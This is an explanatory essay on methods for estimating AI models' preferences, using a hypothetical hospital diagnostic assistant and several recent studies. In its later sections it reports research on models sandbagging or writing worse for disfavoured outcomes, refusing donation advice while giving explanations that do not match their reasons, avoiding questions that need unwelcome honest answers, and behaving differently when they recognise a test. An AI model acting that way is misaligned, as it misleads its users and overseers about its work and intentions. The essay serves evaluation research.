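| Fitted costs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
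| Always defer | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 |

An evaluator who fitted and scored the costs on all ten patients together would report 80%, which beats the constant rule, but on the held-out patients the fitted costs do worse than that rule. They may have captured nothing about this assistant except its habit of deferring.

Yamin and colleagues do not describe splitting the cases into fitting and scoring sets in their main text or appendix, and they refer readers to their code for details such as data splits. If they did fit and score the same decisions, the scores are somewhat too high, but probably not by much, because the belief tests used 200 patients per task and the fit adjusts only a few costs. An assistant that tossed a coin between "ill" and "not ill" for 200 patients would match its best-fitting threshold about 55% of the time, instead of 50%. The lack of a comparison with a constant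 rule matters far more, since constant deferral can raise a score to nearly 100%.

A study of hotel bookings has the opposite combination, a baseline but no split. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone and cancellation terms. From 240 such choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each feature and divided it by the weight on price to get the extra amount the model would pay for that feature. This again uses only ratios, with money as the unit.

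They measured fit by comparing the log-likelihood *L* of the choices under the full formula with that under a formula that knows only how often the model picks option A or option B:

$$\text{pseudo-}R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{constant}}}$$

A score of 0 means the room features don't help predict the model's choices, and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty. A model that always picked option A would score 0, even though its choices would be predictable. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.92. Reusens and colleagues say they didn't hold out any choices because they wanted to explain behaviour rather than predict it. Overfitting can't account for these results, because fitting seven features to 240 random choices would yield a score of only about 0.02.

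They also tried four smaller models, but excluded them from the main results because they fitted poorly, favoured the first option or seemed to prefer higher prices. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to interpret the remaining estimates. But the average fit of the remaining models would be a poor guide to how often language models have consistent preferences, since the researchers had already removed models that appeared not to have them.

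Their method failed when a model followed a single rule. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers couldn't estimate its other preferences. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time. That left fewer than 12 choices to show what else influenced their choices, and the resulting estimates implied that both would pay to avoid a harbour view. An estimate of how heavily an assistant weighs a missed illness would be similarly unreliable if the assistant deferred on 190 of 200 patients.

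For a three-way decision like the hospital's, the evaluator can add another baseline by shuffling the reported probabilities among the patients and repeating the whole procedure. Shuffling doesn't change how often the assistant took each action, but it removes any link between its decisions and its beliefs. If the score barely falls, the beliefs contributed little to it.

### Intervals and errors in the beliefs

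A report should give the held-out score, the constant rule's score for comparison, the share of patients who received each action, and an interval for every estimate. In the invented example, three matches out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. With 200 patients, a score of 75% has an interval of roughly 69% to 81%. Asking about each of the 200 patients five times gives less information than asking about 1,000 patients once, because repeated answers about the same record tend to agree.

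Evaluators usually get intervals for the cost ratios with the *bootstrap*. They repeatedly resample the original patients with replacement and refit the costs each time to see how much they vary. Each patient drawn should come with all of their repeated decisions. Yamin and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for their ratios. These intervals reflect only the variation from which cases were sampled, so they leave out other effects, such as the order in which options are presented. When Reusens and colleagues presented the same pairs of rooms in the opposite order, the amount GPT-4o would pay for a harbour view rose from about HK$116 to HK$365.

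Yamin and colleagues separately checked how much errors in the reported probabilities affect the cost ratios. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the typical baseline cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Replacing each probability with the average of five reports changed the ratios by less than 2%. The ratios changed more when the probabilities came from prompts that also stated a set of costs, especially for Llama 4 Scout, whose missed-illness ratio typically moved by about 0.6.

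These results are less reassuring than they look. If a model defers on nearly everyone, its fitted deferral cost will be close to zero whatever probabilities the evaluator uses, so the estimate would be stable even if those probabilities were wrong. Random noise also partly averages out over many patients, but a consistent distortion does not average out.

The assistant that halved its reported probabilities appeared to have a missed-illness cost of 12 instead of 4. Halving the odds instead would make the cost appear to be 10, and doubling them would make it appear to be 1.5. None of these distortions changes the consistency score, because the fitted thresholds move with the reports. The evaluator should therefore repeat the fit with the reported odds halved and doubled, and publish the resulting range of costs. If the hospital would object to a cost of 1.5 but not to one of 10, it can't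 yet decide from these data whether to object.

The score also counts all mismatches equally. Under the hospital's penalties, measured in units of a false alarm, deferring on a patient with a 52% chance of illness is worse than saying "ill" by only 0.02, while saying "not ill" at 90% is worse by 3.5. Reporting the average extra penalty of the mismatches would distinguish an assistant that hesitates near its thresholds from one that occasionally makes a terrible decision by its own standard.

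### Reading preferences from token scores

A recorded decision shows which action the model took but not how strongly it favoured that action. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can often measure the strength of that preference directly. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer has to be a single token, such as A or B, the gap between the two scores gives the odds exactly. At the standard sampling temperature, a gap of 2 means the model picks A over B about 88% of the time. Estimating that figure to within five percentage points from sampled answers would take about 160 queries.

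Buchanan and Foster used this method to study the investment choices of seven models with public weights. For five closed models, they sampled answers repeatedly and used maximum likelihood instead. They presented each pair in both orders so they could separate position bias from preference. If the first option's score minus the second's is 3 in one order and −1 in the other, half the difference between those two numbers, 2, reflects the investments, and half their sum, 1, reflects the position.

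It is trivially true that the scores behave like utilities within a single prompt, because the model is most likely to choose whichever option has the highest score. The claim can fail only when one formula has to account for the gaps in many different prompts. Buchanan and Foster used

$$s_A - s_B = \kappa\,\bigl[(\mu_A - \mu_B) - r\,(m_A - m_B)\bigr], \qquad m = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

where μ is an investment's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percentage points, *s* is a token's score, κ measures how strongly the scores respond to value, and *r* measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with *r* between 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. A model at the low end of that range would favour the riskier investment, and one at the high end would favour the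 safer one.

For the models with public weights, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps. But the researchers had selected the pairs to make the estimates precise, which favoured pairs with large differences in risk and return. On pairs drawn at random from the same pool, the formula explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of *r* changed by at most 12%. The fit therefore depends as much on the test cases as on the model, and a hospital that tested its assistant mainly on patients with clear-cut cases would also get an inflated figure.

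Rewording the prompt sometimes had much larger effects. When the researchers listed the same investments in a compact format, the estimate of *r* for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091, with a standard error of only 0.0004, to 0.0002, which is almost indifference to risk. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings, so it makes more sense to say that model has a risk attitude.

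To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained known preferences into Llama 3.1 8B and then estimated them from pairs they hadn't used in training. They recovered 0.00456 for a target *r* of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95% intervals, but they fall slightly outside the intervals calculated from its standard errors. The errors are tiny compared with the differences between models. This is a useful check that the method works where it should, but the training used the same formula as the estimate, so success doesn't show that the formula describes models that weren't trained this way.

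The hospital could apply the method to an assistant that answers with one token for "ill", "not ill" or "defer". With the hospital's costs and noise of 0.1, the score for "ill" should exceed the score for "defer" by 10(*p* − 0.5), and the score for "defer" should exceed the score for "not ill" by 40(*p* − 0.125). Each gap is a straight line when plotted against the reported probability, and crosses zero at one of the assistant's thresholds. The thresholds imply that a missed illness costs (1 − 0.5)/0.125 = 4 times as much as a false alarm. The slopes independently give the same ratio, 40/10 = 4.

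The evaluator needs the slopes to test the fitted costs, because some costs will always match the thresholds. If the thresholds implied a ratio of 4 and the slopes a ratio of 1.5, no single set of costs with constant noise could explain the assistant's scores. Sampled decisions contain the same information, but the evaluator would need many repetitions near each threshold to measure the slopes.

Token scores are less helpful for a model that reasons before it answers. The model has usually written its conclusion by the time it produces the final token, so the scores mostly reflect that conclusion. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason first, the estimate of *r* fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 9B. A hospital whose assistant will reason about each patient should therefore estimate the assistant's costs from decisions made after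 reasoning, even though this takes many more queries.

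## Trying the estimate on decisions of a different kind

If fitted costs predict an assistant's decisions about new patients, the evaluator has found a regularity in how the assistant answers one prompt. The evaluator usually wants to know more, such as whether the same costs guide the assistant when it chooses which patient a doctor should see first. Held-out patients can't show this, because they come with the same instructions and the same three possible answers as the patients used for fitting.

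A model's answers can be consistent without expressing a preference. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models to put 36 possible recipients of donations in alphabetical order, both by comparing pairs and by writing out the whole list. The two orderings agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.999, where 1 means an identical order. A utility function fitted to the pairwise answers would predict pairs left out of the fitting very well, but that wouldn't show that the models prefer recipients whose names come earlier in the alphabet. When the researchers asked which recipients did the most good, the two methods agreed slightly less well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

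### Freezing the estimate

A stronger test uses the estimate to predict behaviour in another task:

1. Estimate the utility function from one kind of decision, and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Pick a second task in which an agent with this utility function would act differently from an agent with another one, and write down the prediction.
3. Run the second task in new conversations, and have someone who doesn't know the prediction score the results.
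4. Include a *positive control*, which is a change to the second task that ought to alter the model's behaviour even if the estimate is wrong.

Suppose the hospital gives the diagnostic assistant one perfectly accurate blood test to use on either of two patients, one with a 5% chance of illness and the other with a 90% chance. The hospital assigns a cost of 4 to a missed illness and 1 to a false alarm. Without the test, the best answer is "not ill" for the first patient, with an expected cost of 0.2, and "ill" for the second, with an expected cost of 0.1. Testing a patient would eliminate that patient's expected cost, so the assistant should test the first. If a missed illness were only as bad as a false alarm, the first patient's expected cost would fall to 0.05, and the assistant should test the second. An evaluator who has fitted a missed-illness cost of 4 can therefore predict that the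 assistant will test the first patient, even though this decision doesn't require it to answer "ill", "not ill" or "defer".

If the assistant gives the test to the second patient, the prediction has failed. The fitted costs may not guide this decision, or the assistant may not understand what a test is worth. As a positive control, the evaluator can tell the assistant in one conversation that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and in another that the two are equally bad. If it makes the same choice both times, the failed prediction is only weak evidence against the fitted costs.

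A successful prediction avoids the circularity of a fitted score because the evaluator fixed the costs before seeing any of these choices. But the second task can still be essentially the same as the first, which makes some of the published results hard to interpret.

### From forced choices to free-form answers

The best-known attempt to go beyond the original format is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each model each question ten times in each order, to cancel out any habit of picking the same letter.

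To get utilities from these answers, they used a *Thurstonian* formula, a noisy choice rule in which each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The curve for outcome *x* has a mean μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

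Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time. Unlike the softmax rule, this formula allows a different amount of noise for each outcome, so it can describe a model that has firm preferences about kayaks but not about carbon taxes.

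There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and the researchers asked about only roughly 9,000. They began with random pairs and fitted the utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, because the ranking was least certain there.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs. When Mazeika and colleagues put coin flips through the same procedure, it predicted only 50.3%, so GPT-4o's high score doesn't come from testing the utilities on the same choices used to fit them. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or placed the question after pages of unrelated programming work. This suggests the utilities don't depend much on wording, but every variation was still a question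 about which of two outcomes the model prefers.

The researchers therefore added questions without a list of options. In one, they asked the model which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. They then counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility among all the possible answers. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. From this and other results, the researchers concluded in the February 2025 version of the paper that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

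The free-form test is independent of the fit in some ways, because a model can't get a high score by favouring the letter A and has to produce the winning option instead of recognising it. A score of 60% is more impressive the more possible answers there are, since guessing would succeed half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

But both formats ask the model what it would prefer in an imaginary situation. A model trained on a lot of text about one famous painting may name it in both, without the fitted utility affecting the second answer. An evaluator could check this by comparing the 60% with the score of a simple rule, such as always naming the best-known painting. The conference version of the paper makes only the more careful claim that the models' values are correlated with their behaviour, although its opening diagram still presents utility maximisation as shaping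 what models do.

Retraining one model gave a little more evidence. Llama 3.1 8B had a free-form score of 36.6%. After Mazeika and colleagues trained it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which changed many of its pairwise answers, its score was 30.0%. They take this as a sign that the model still used its utilities. Another possible reason the score didn't fall further is that the training barely affected how the model ranks things like paintings.

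All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The strongest were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the free-form score rose with capability, so 60% may be too low for current models. Later critics have raised the separate question of whether the pairwise choices respond properly when someone improves one of the options.

### Work done for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models will work for what they prefer, as people usually do. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas. Three areas were about saving lives (of people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species), and the fourth was about political policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Some of these choices were easy to predict,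 because the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group to saving fewer. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, where the options did not include numbers of lives saved.

The researchers then had the models write persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Two versions of each prompt differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

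The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the preferred outcome's share to about 50.6%.

The positive control rules out two other explanations for this result, that the models always write equally well and that the judges can't tell good work from slightly better work. Zhou and Ackerman promised funding for a children's hospital in both versions of the prompt, and ended one version with an appeal to produce the best text possible. The text written after the appeal won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced text that won 61.2%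 of comparisons.

The project's own history shows that a null result can mislead without such a control. In *Do LLMs have desires?*, Ackerman explains that the researchers first considered standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but that a strong appeal for effort did not improve the models' scores on them. On one of these tests, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7% of the problems when the prompt promised a preferred outcome, 59.5% when it promised a low-ranked one, and 57.3% when it promised nothing. This resembles the finding in the writing tasks, but it is weak evidence about the models' desires because the appeal for effort did not raise their scores either.

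The appeal for effort shows that the writing can improve and that the judges notice. But the appeal is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions, so it doesn't show that a promised outcome can affect the writing at all. Zhou and Ackerman therefore also promised outcomes that most models have probably learned to treat as harmful, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. They discarded refusals and compared the remaining texts with ones written for the same competition without a sponsor. The texts written for harmful outcomes won only 40.5% of the time.

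So the models did react to what the sponsor promised, at least when it was terrible, but they may not have believed the promise. Safety training could easily make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it expects anyone to build them. When a reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake, Ackerman replied that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their written reasoning. The researchers ran the main experiments without reasoning, but they repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on and again found no advantage for preferred outcomes.

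### What the null result rules out

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives. That seems right for these seven models and four tasks. Ackerman goes further in a post, calling the preferences behaviourally inert and suggesting that those that look misaligned are probably not a safety concern. The experiment gives much weaker support for this broader claim.

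A translator who would donate to a hospital but never to an opera house may still translate equally well for both, because she takes pride in her work. Her preference would show in her donations but not in the quality of her translations. Similarly, a language model could write equally good essays whatever the prize and still favour one outcome over another when it has to choose.

An agent maximising the fitted utility might not even treat the two prompts differently. Saving one cockroach is at or near the bottom of every model's ranking of animals, but it is presumably still better than saving none. If the agent has no reason to save effort, it should do its best for either prize and try less hard only when the prize is worse than none. The fitted utilities can't identify those cases, because they compare outcomes only with one another.

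The data contain a hint of this pattern. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably go with more wins, but in the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces the extra wins to the political policies and attributes them to the models doing worse work for policies they ranked low. Highly ranked policies didn't lead to better texts than a prompt that promised nothing.

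However, the result of the effort control conflicts with this defence of the fitted utilities. If effort were free and the models were maximising these utilities, they would already have been writing as well as they could for the children's hospital, and an appeal to try harder would have changed nothing. The appeal improved their writing, so they had not been writing as well as they could. Promising one of the model's top-ranked outcomes didn't produce this improvement, since those texts won 48.6% of comparisons with the ones written for the hospital without an appeal.

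The null result is therefore good evidence against the idea that a model pursues its highly ranked outcomes by every means available. It is much weaker evidence about decisions, where a preference could affect the choice without any extra effort from the model. Zhou and Ackerman say they left out the most capable models because of the cost, so the result may not hold for those models.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

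Slama and colleagues tested their five models' decisions as well as the quality of their work. For every pair among 72 entities, they asked each model which had the more positive impact on the world, and they took the resulting ranking as that model's preferences. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked the model which of the two entities to donate it to.

The ranking predicted this advice closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user instead wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. These results suggest that such preferences influence the model's advice, which matters to anyone who asks a model where to donate.

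But the donation question is very close to the original one. A helpful adviser would recommend whichever recipient it thinks does more good, so the same judgement can answer both questions whether or not the model cares about the outcome. The shared pairwise format also seems to contribute to the agreement. The pairwise ranking matched the pairwise donation advice more closely than it matched the models' direct rankings of who does the most good, though the direct rankings covered only half as many entities.

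Refusals are a more demanding test, because nobody asked the models to rank anything by how readily they would discuss it. In most experiments, the researchers used prompts that made the models begin with a statement of compliance. Without that statement, the models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each question until they got an answer, up to 100 times. Questions about entities lower in a model's ranking took more attempts, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83 across the five models.

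This is evidence that the ranking predicts more than answers to similar questions. It doesn't show that a low ranking causes refusals, since controversy about an organisation could cause both. The models' explanations weren't a reliable guide to why they refused, either. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their favourite entities, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving their least favourite.

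The results on quality of work resemble those of Zhou and Ackerman. The five models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who promised to donate the prize money to a given entity. Two were more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the two positive cases, the correlation between rank and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation can be high despite such a small difference because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises.

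Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including security challenges, and found no significant effect of preference. They caution that the experiment was too small to detect a small effect. It also had no condition known to change performance on these tasks, and the researchers chose security challenges that models usually solve, which left little room for improvement. This null result therefore deserves less weight than the one on writing.

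The question behind these experiments is whether models might *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. Slama and colleagues say they did not measure this directly, and they suppressed the models' reasoning as far as they could, which would leave little opportunity to plan deliberately. An evaluator can reasonably use a fitted ranking to predict what a model will recommend, but has little basis for using it to predict how well the model will do a job. How well predictions match behavior can also vary within one task. In the strategic games of *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), predictions from separately elicited preferences were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

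### Hypothetical and real choices

When a model says that it would save a painting from a fire, it is answering a question about an imaginary case. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have sometimes mistaken such answers for revealed preferences. Their example is a 2025 experiment in which Gu, Wang and Han asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told them that they controlled a trolley heading towards five people. Gu, Wang and Han counted the second answer as a revealed preference. But the models had no good reason to think that the trolley existed, so both answers were about imaginary cases.

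In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models had to do the task they picked. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then started work. Some tasks were long pieces of professional work. To save money, the researchers cut off the output after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

Choices of this kind showed that the models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency that asking them directly might well have missed. The estimates imply that, given two questions that were otherwise alike, a model would choose the one likely to require an unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. This might matter to a hospital, because an assistant that can choose which messages to answer first could keep putting off the patients with bad results.

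These choices are real in that they determine what the model does next. Whether the model has anything at stake is less clear, because nobody knows if doing a tedious task is bad for it. The study also didn't include matching hypothetical choices, so we can't tell from it whether having to do the work changed what the models picked. An evaluator could test this by presenting the same pairs of tasks in two sets of conversations, one in which the model only says which task it would choose and one in which it also has to do that task.

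One part of the study does compare two kinds of behaviour. The researchers first let the models write about anything they liked, and 84% of their essays were contemplative. They then used a language model to generate questions that would lead to similar writing, and mixed these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the generated questions to all nine categories of real ones. The models' free writing thus predicted their later choices. But the wording may explain part of this, because people wrote the real questions, a language model wrote the generated ones, and the study also found that models prefer well-written questions.

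Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a problem for their experiments than for most, because the choices have consequences and it is rarely obvious which one an evaluator would want. But a diagnostic assistant can easily guess that a hospital wants it to be careful, so its answer to "Would you refer this patient?" may be a poor guide to how often it refers patients once it can place the referrals itself.

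Anthropic has also published preference tests of its Claude models in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report the models' revealed preferences on only five dimensions: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. Because the tests cover only Claude models, they can't show whether other companies' models have the same preferences.

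The Claude 4 card did include a zero point, which the rankings of Zhou and Ackerman lack. As *Do LLMs have stable preferences?* explains, Anthropic turned the choices between tasks into ratings and set the rating of opting out to zero, so a negative rating marks a task that the model would opt out of. With a similar zero point for outcomes, an evaluator could predict which promised outcomes should make a model's work worse than if it had been promised nothing. The evaluator could test that prediction even if the model has no tendency to avoid effort.

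## Changing the options in ways whose effect is known

When a fitted utility function fails to predict a new kind of decision, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the estimate was wrong or the new task was too different. A narrower test that requires no fitting is to take one preference from the model, change the options so that logic or arithmetic determines how the answer should change, and check whether it changes that way.

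Suppose the diagnostic assistant is asked which of two patients a doctor should see first, and it picks Anna over Ben. The evaluator adds a warning sign to Anna's record, leaves Ben's unchanged, and asks again in a new conversation. The assistant should still pick Anna. The first choice is entirely the assistant's own, and the hospital doesn't need to know whether it was right. The evaluator assumes only that the sign makes the illness more likely and that a more likely illness is a reason to see a patient sooner. If the assistant now picks Ben, no standard consistent with those assumptions can justify both choices.

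Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the idea dates from 1998 and is appealing mainly because one rule about how outputs should change can check any number of automatically generated inputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied it to AI decisions that people can't easily verify. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. As they point out, such a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which.

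The known effect can also be no change, as when Buchanan and Foster added a clearly worse third investment to a choice between two others.

### Seven versions of each outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this design to check the claim of Mazeika and colleagues that language models have coherent values. They took outcomes from that study's list and built a *ladder* of seven versions of each, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. One ladder, from MINT Lab's slides for the same project (also titled *Incoherent Values?*), is about a person who feels happy for ten minutes. At step one the person feels only a faint flicker of contentment, at step four they are happy, and at step seven they are happier than they have ever been.

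A model that prefers ordinary happiness for a person to saving an alligator's life should also prefer intense happiness for the person to saving the alligator, since it presumably prefers intense happiness to ordinary happiness. If it chooses to save the alligator over giving the person intense happiness, its preferences are circular.

The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 outside statements, such as the one about the alligator. For each pair, they asked each model 20 times which state of the world it would prefer, ten times in each order. A step's win rate is the share of answers that favour it. A ladder's seven win rates against one outside statement form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes the *strict monotonicity* test if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The first two rows below adapt an example from the study, and the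 other two are invented.

| | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | Pass |
| One small dip | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% | Fail |
| Always saves the alligator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Pass |
| Always picks the first option listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Pass |

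When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When the steps were compared with the outside statements, only 59.5% of curves never dipped. That share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Six models were tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of passing curves for five of them, with the largest increase for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. It lowered the share for GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare because the GPT-5.4 family had less room to reason, with output limits of 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models.

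Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, did about as well without reasoning as GPT-5.4 did with it. This counts against the view that coherence simply grows with scale. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may make the small models more coherent.

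### What a dip can mean

The gap between 97% and 60% is less serious than it looks because the two figures measure different things. A model can choose correctly between two steps in nearly every direct comparison and still fail a curve because of one answer in 20.

Chance alone can produce a dip. If a model's true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 60%, and each of the 20 trials per step is an independent draw, the better step will have the lower measured rate about one time in five. If the true rates rise evenly from 20% to 80%, most measured curves would contain at least one dip. Chance probably has a smaller effect here, because the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model repeat nearly the same answer. But the 20 trials are then little more than two prompts asked ten times each, so a quirk in how the model responds to one sentence won't average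 out.

The sentences differ in more than the intended property. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step is the short original statement, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the longer and more vivid versions around it. If a model slightly favours detailed descriptions, its curve would tend to dip at step four. In the slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for happiness against the alligator falls there, though it also falls between steps six and seven. Rewriting every step in several ways and checking whether the same dips return would show whether they come from the wording or from real preferences.

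In an audit, people reviewed the ladders and picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then tested all 146 candidates, and the researchers kept only those whose seven steps it ranked in exactly the intended order. The 97% figure is less impressive as a result, since they had selected ladders that a language model could order. But it still makes it hard to blame the dips on models disagreeing about which step is better.

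The check for unintended changes was more lenient. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step varied only the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, only 9 were clean at every step, and 22 clearly failed. The researchers let the other 115 through as inconclusive, so many of the final 100 ladders may contain other differences that affect a model's decisions. A model judge may also miss flaws that other models share.

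Even a real dip isn't always a contradiction. If the rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers the ladder's version both times, so its preferences don't form a circle. The Thurstonian formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows such falls because it gives each outcome its own noise variance. Suppose saving the alligator has a mean utility of 0, step four has 1 and step five has 1.2, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Step five beats step four 56% of the time, but it beats saving the alligator only 80% of the time, compared with 84% for step four.

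Unequal noise can't push a better option's true win rate below 50%, so a curve that rises above 50% and then falls back below it is much better evidence of incoherence than a curve that only dips. Some of these crossings may still occur only because the model had to choose between human happiness and an alligator's life when it had no settled preference. An appendix to the study defines a count of curves that reliably cross 50% more than once, and another of dips too large to be chance, but gives no results for either.

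Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, but their results varied greatly by topic. Among models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. This is weak evidence, because religion had only one ladder and personal freedom only three. Noise also distorts results most where a model's preferences are weakest, so it wouldn't affect all topics equally.

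*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides better evidence against pure noise. The researchers had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in tasks about city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, inconsistencies of this general kind were too large for a single ranking with equal noise on every item to explain, and they persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

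Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Their formula for such a mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. But it sometimes needed several rankings even for city populations, where only one ranking is correct, so the extra rankings needn't represent different values.

A fixed mixture can't explain dips in the ladder curves either. If every ranking puts intense happiness above ordinary happiness, each one produces a curve that never falls, and so does their average. For a curve to dip, the wording of a step would have to change which ranking the model uses. The same problem affects MINT Lab's suggestion that the base model's low score is strong evidence that such models contain many possible personas.

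### Flat curves

The strict test can also be too easy. A model that always saves the alligator passes, and so does one that always picks the first option. The model that always saves the alligator may have good preferences, since ten minutes of happiness might never outweigh a life. But its flat curve gives no evidence of coherence, because changing the ladder never changed its answer.

This matters for the highest score in the study, that of Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. To detect upward trends, the researchers used the *Jonckheere–Terpstra test*, which checks whether individual answers favour the ladder's version more often at higher steps. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 had a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any model, although 80.1% never dipped. So at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise. GPT-5.4 Nano without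 reasoning had the second-lowest strict score but the third-highest share of upward trends.

Flat curves may also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend. If reasoning makes a model choose the same option almost every time, more of its curves will stay near 0% or 100%, where they are less likely to dip.

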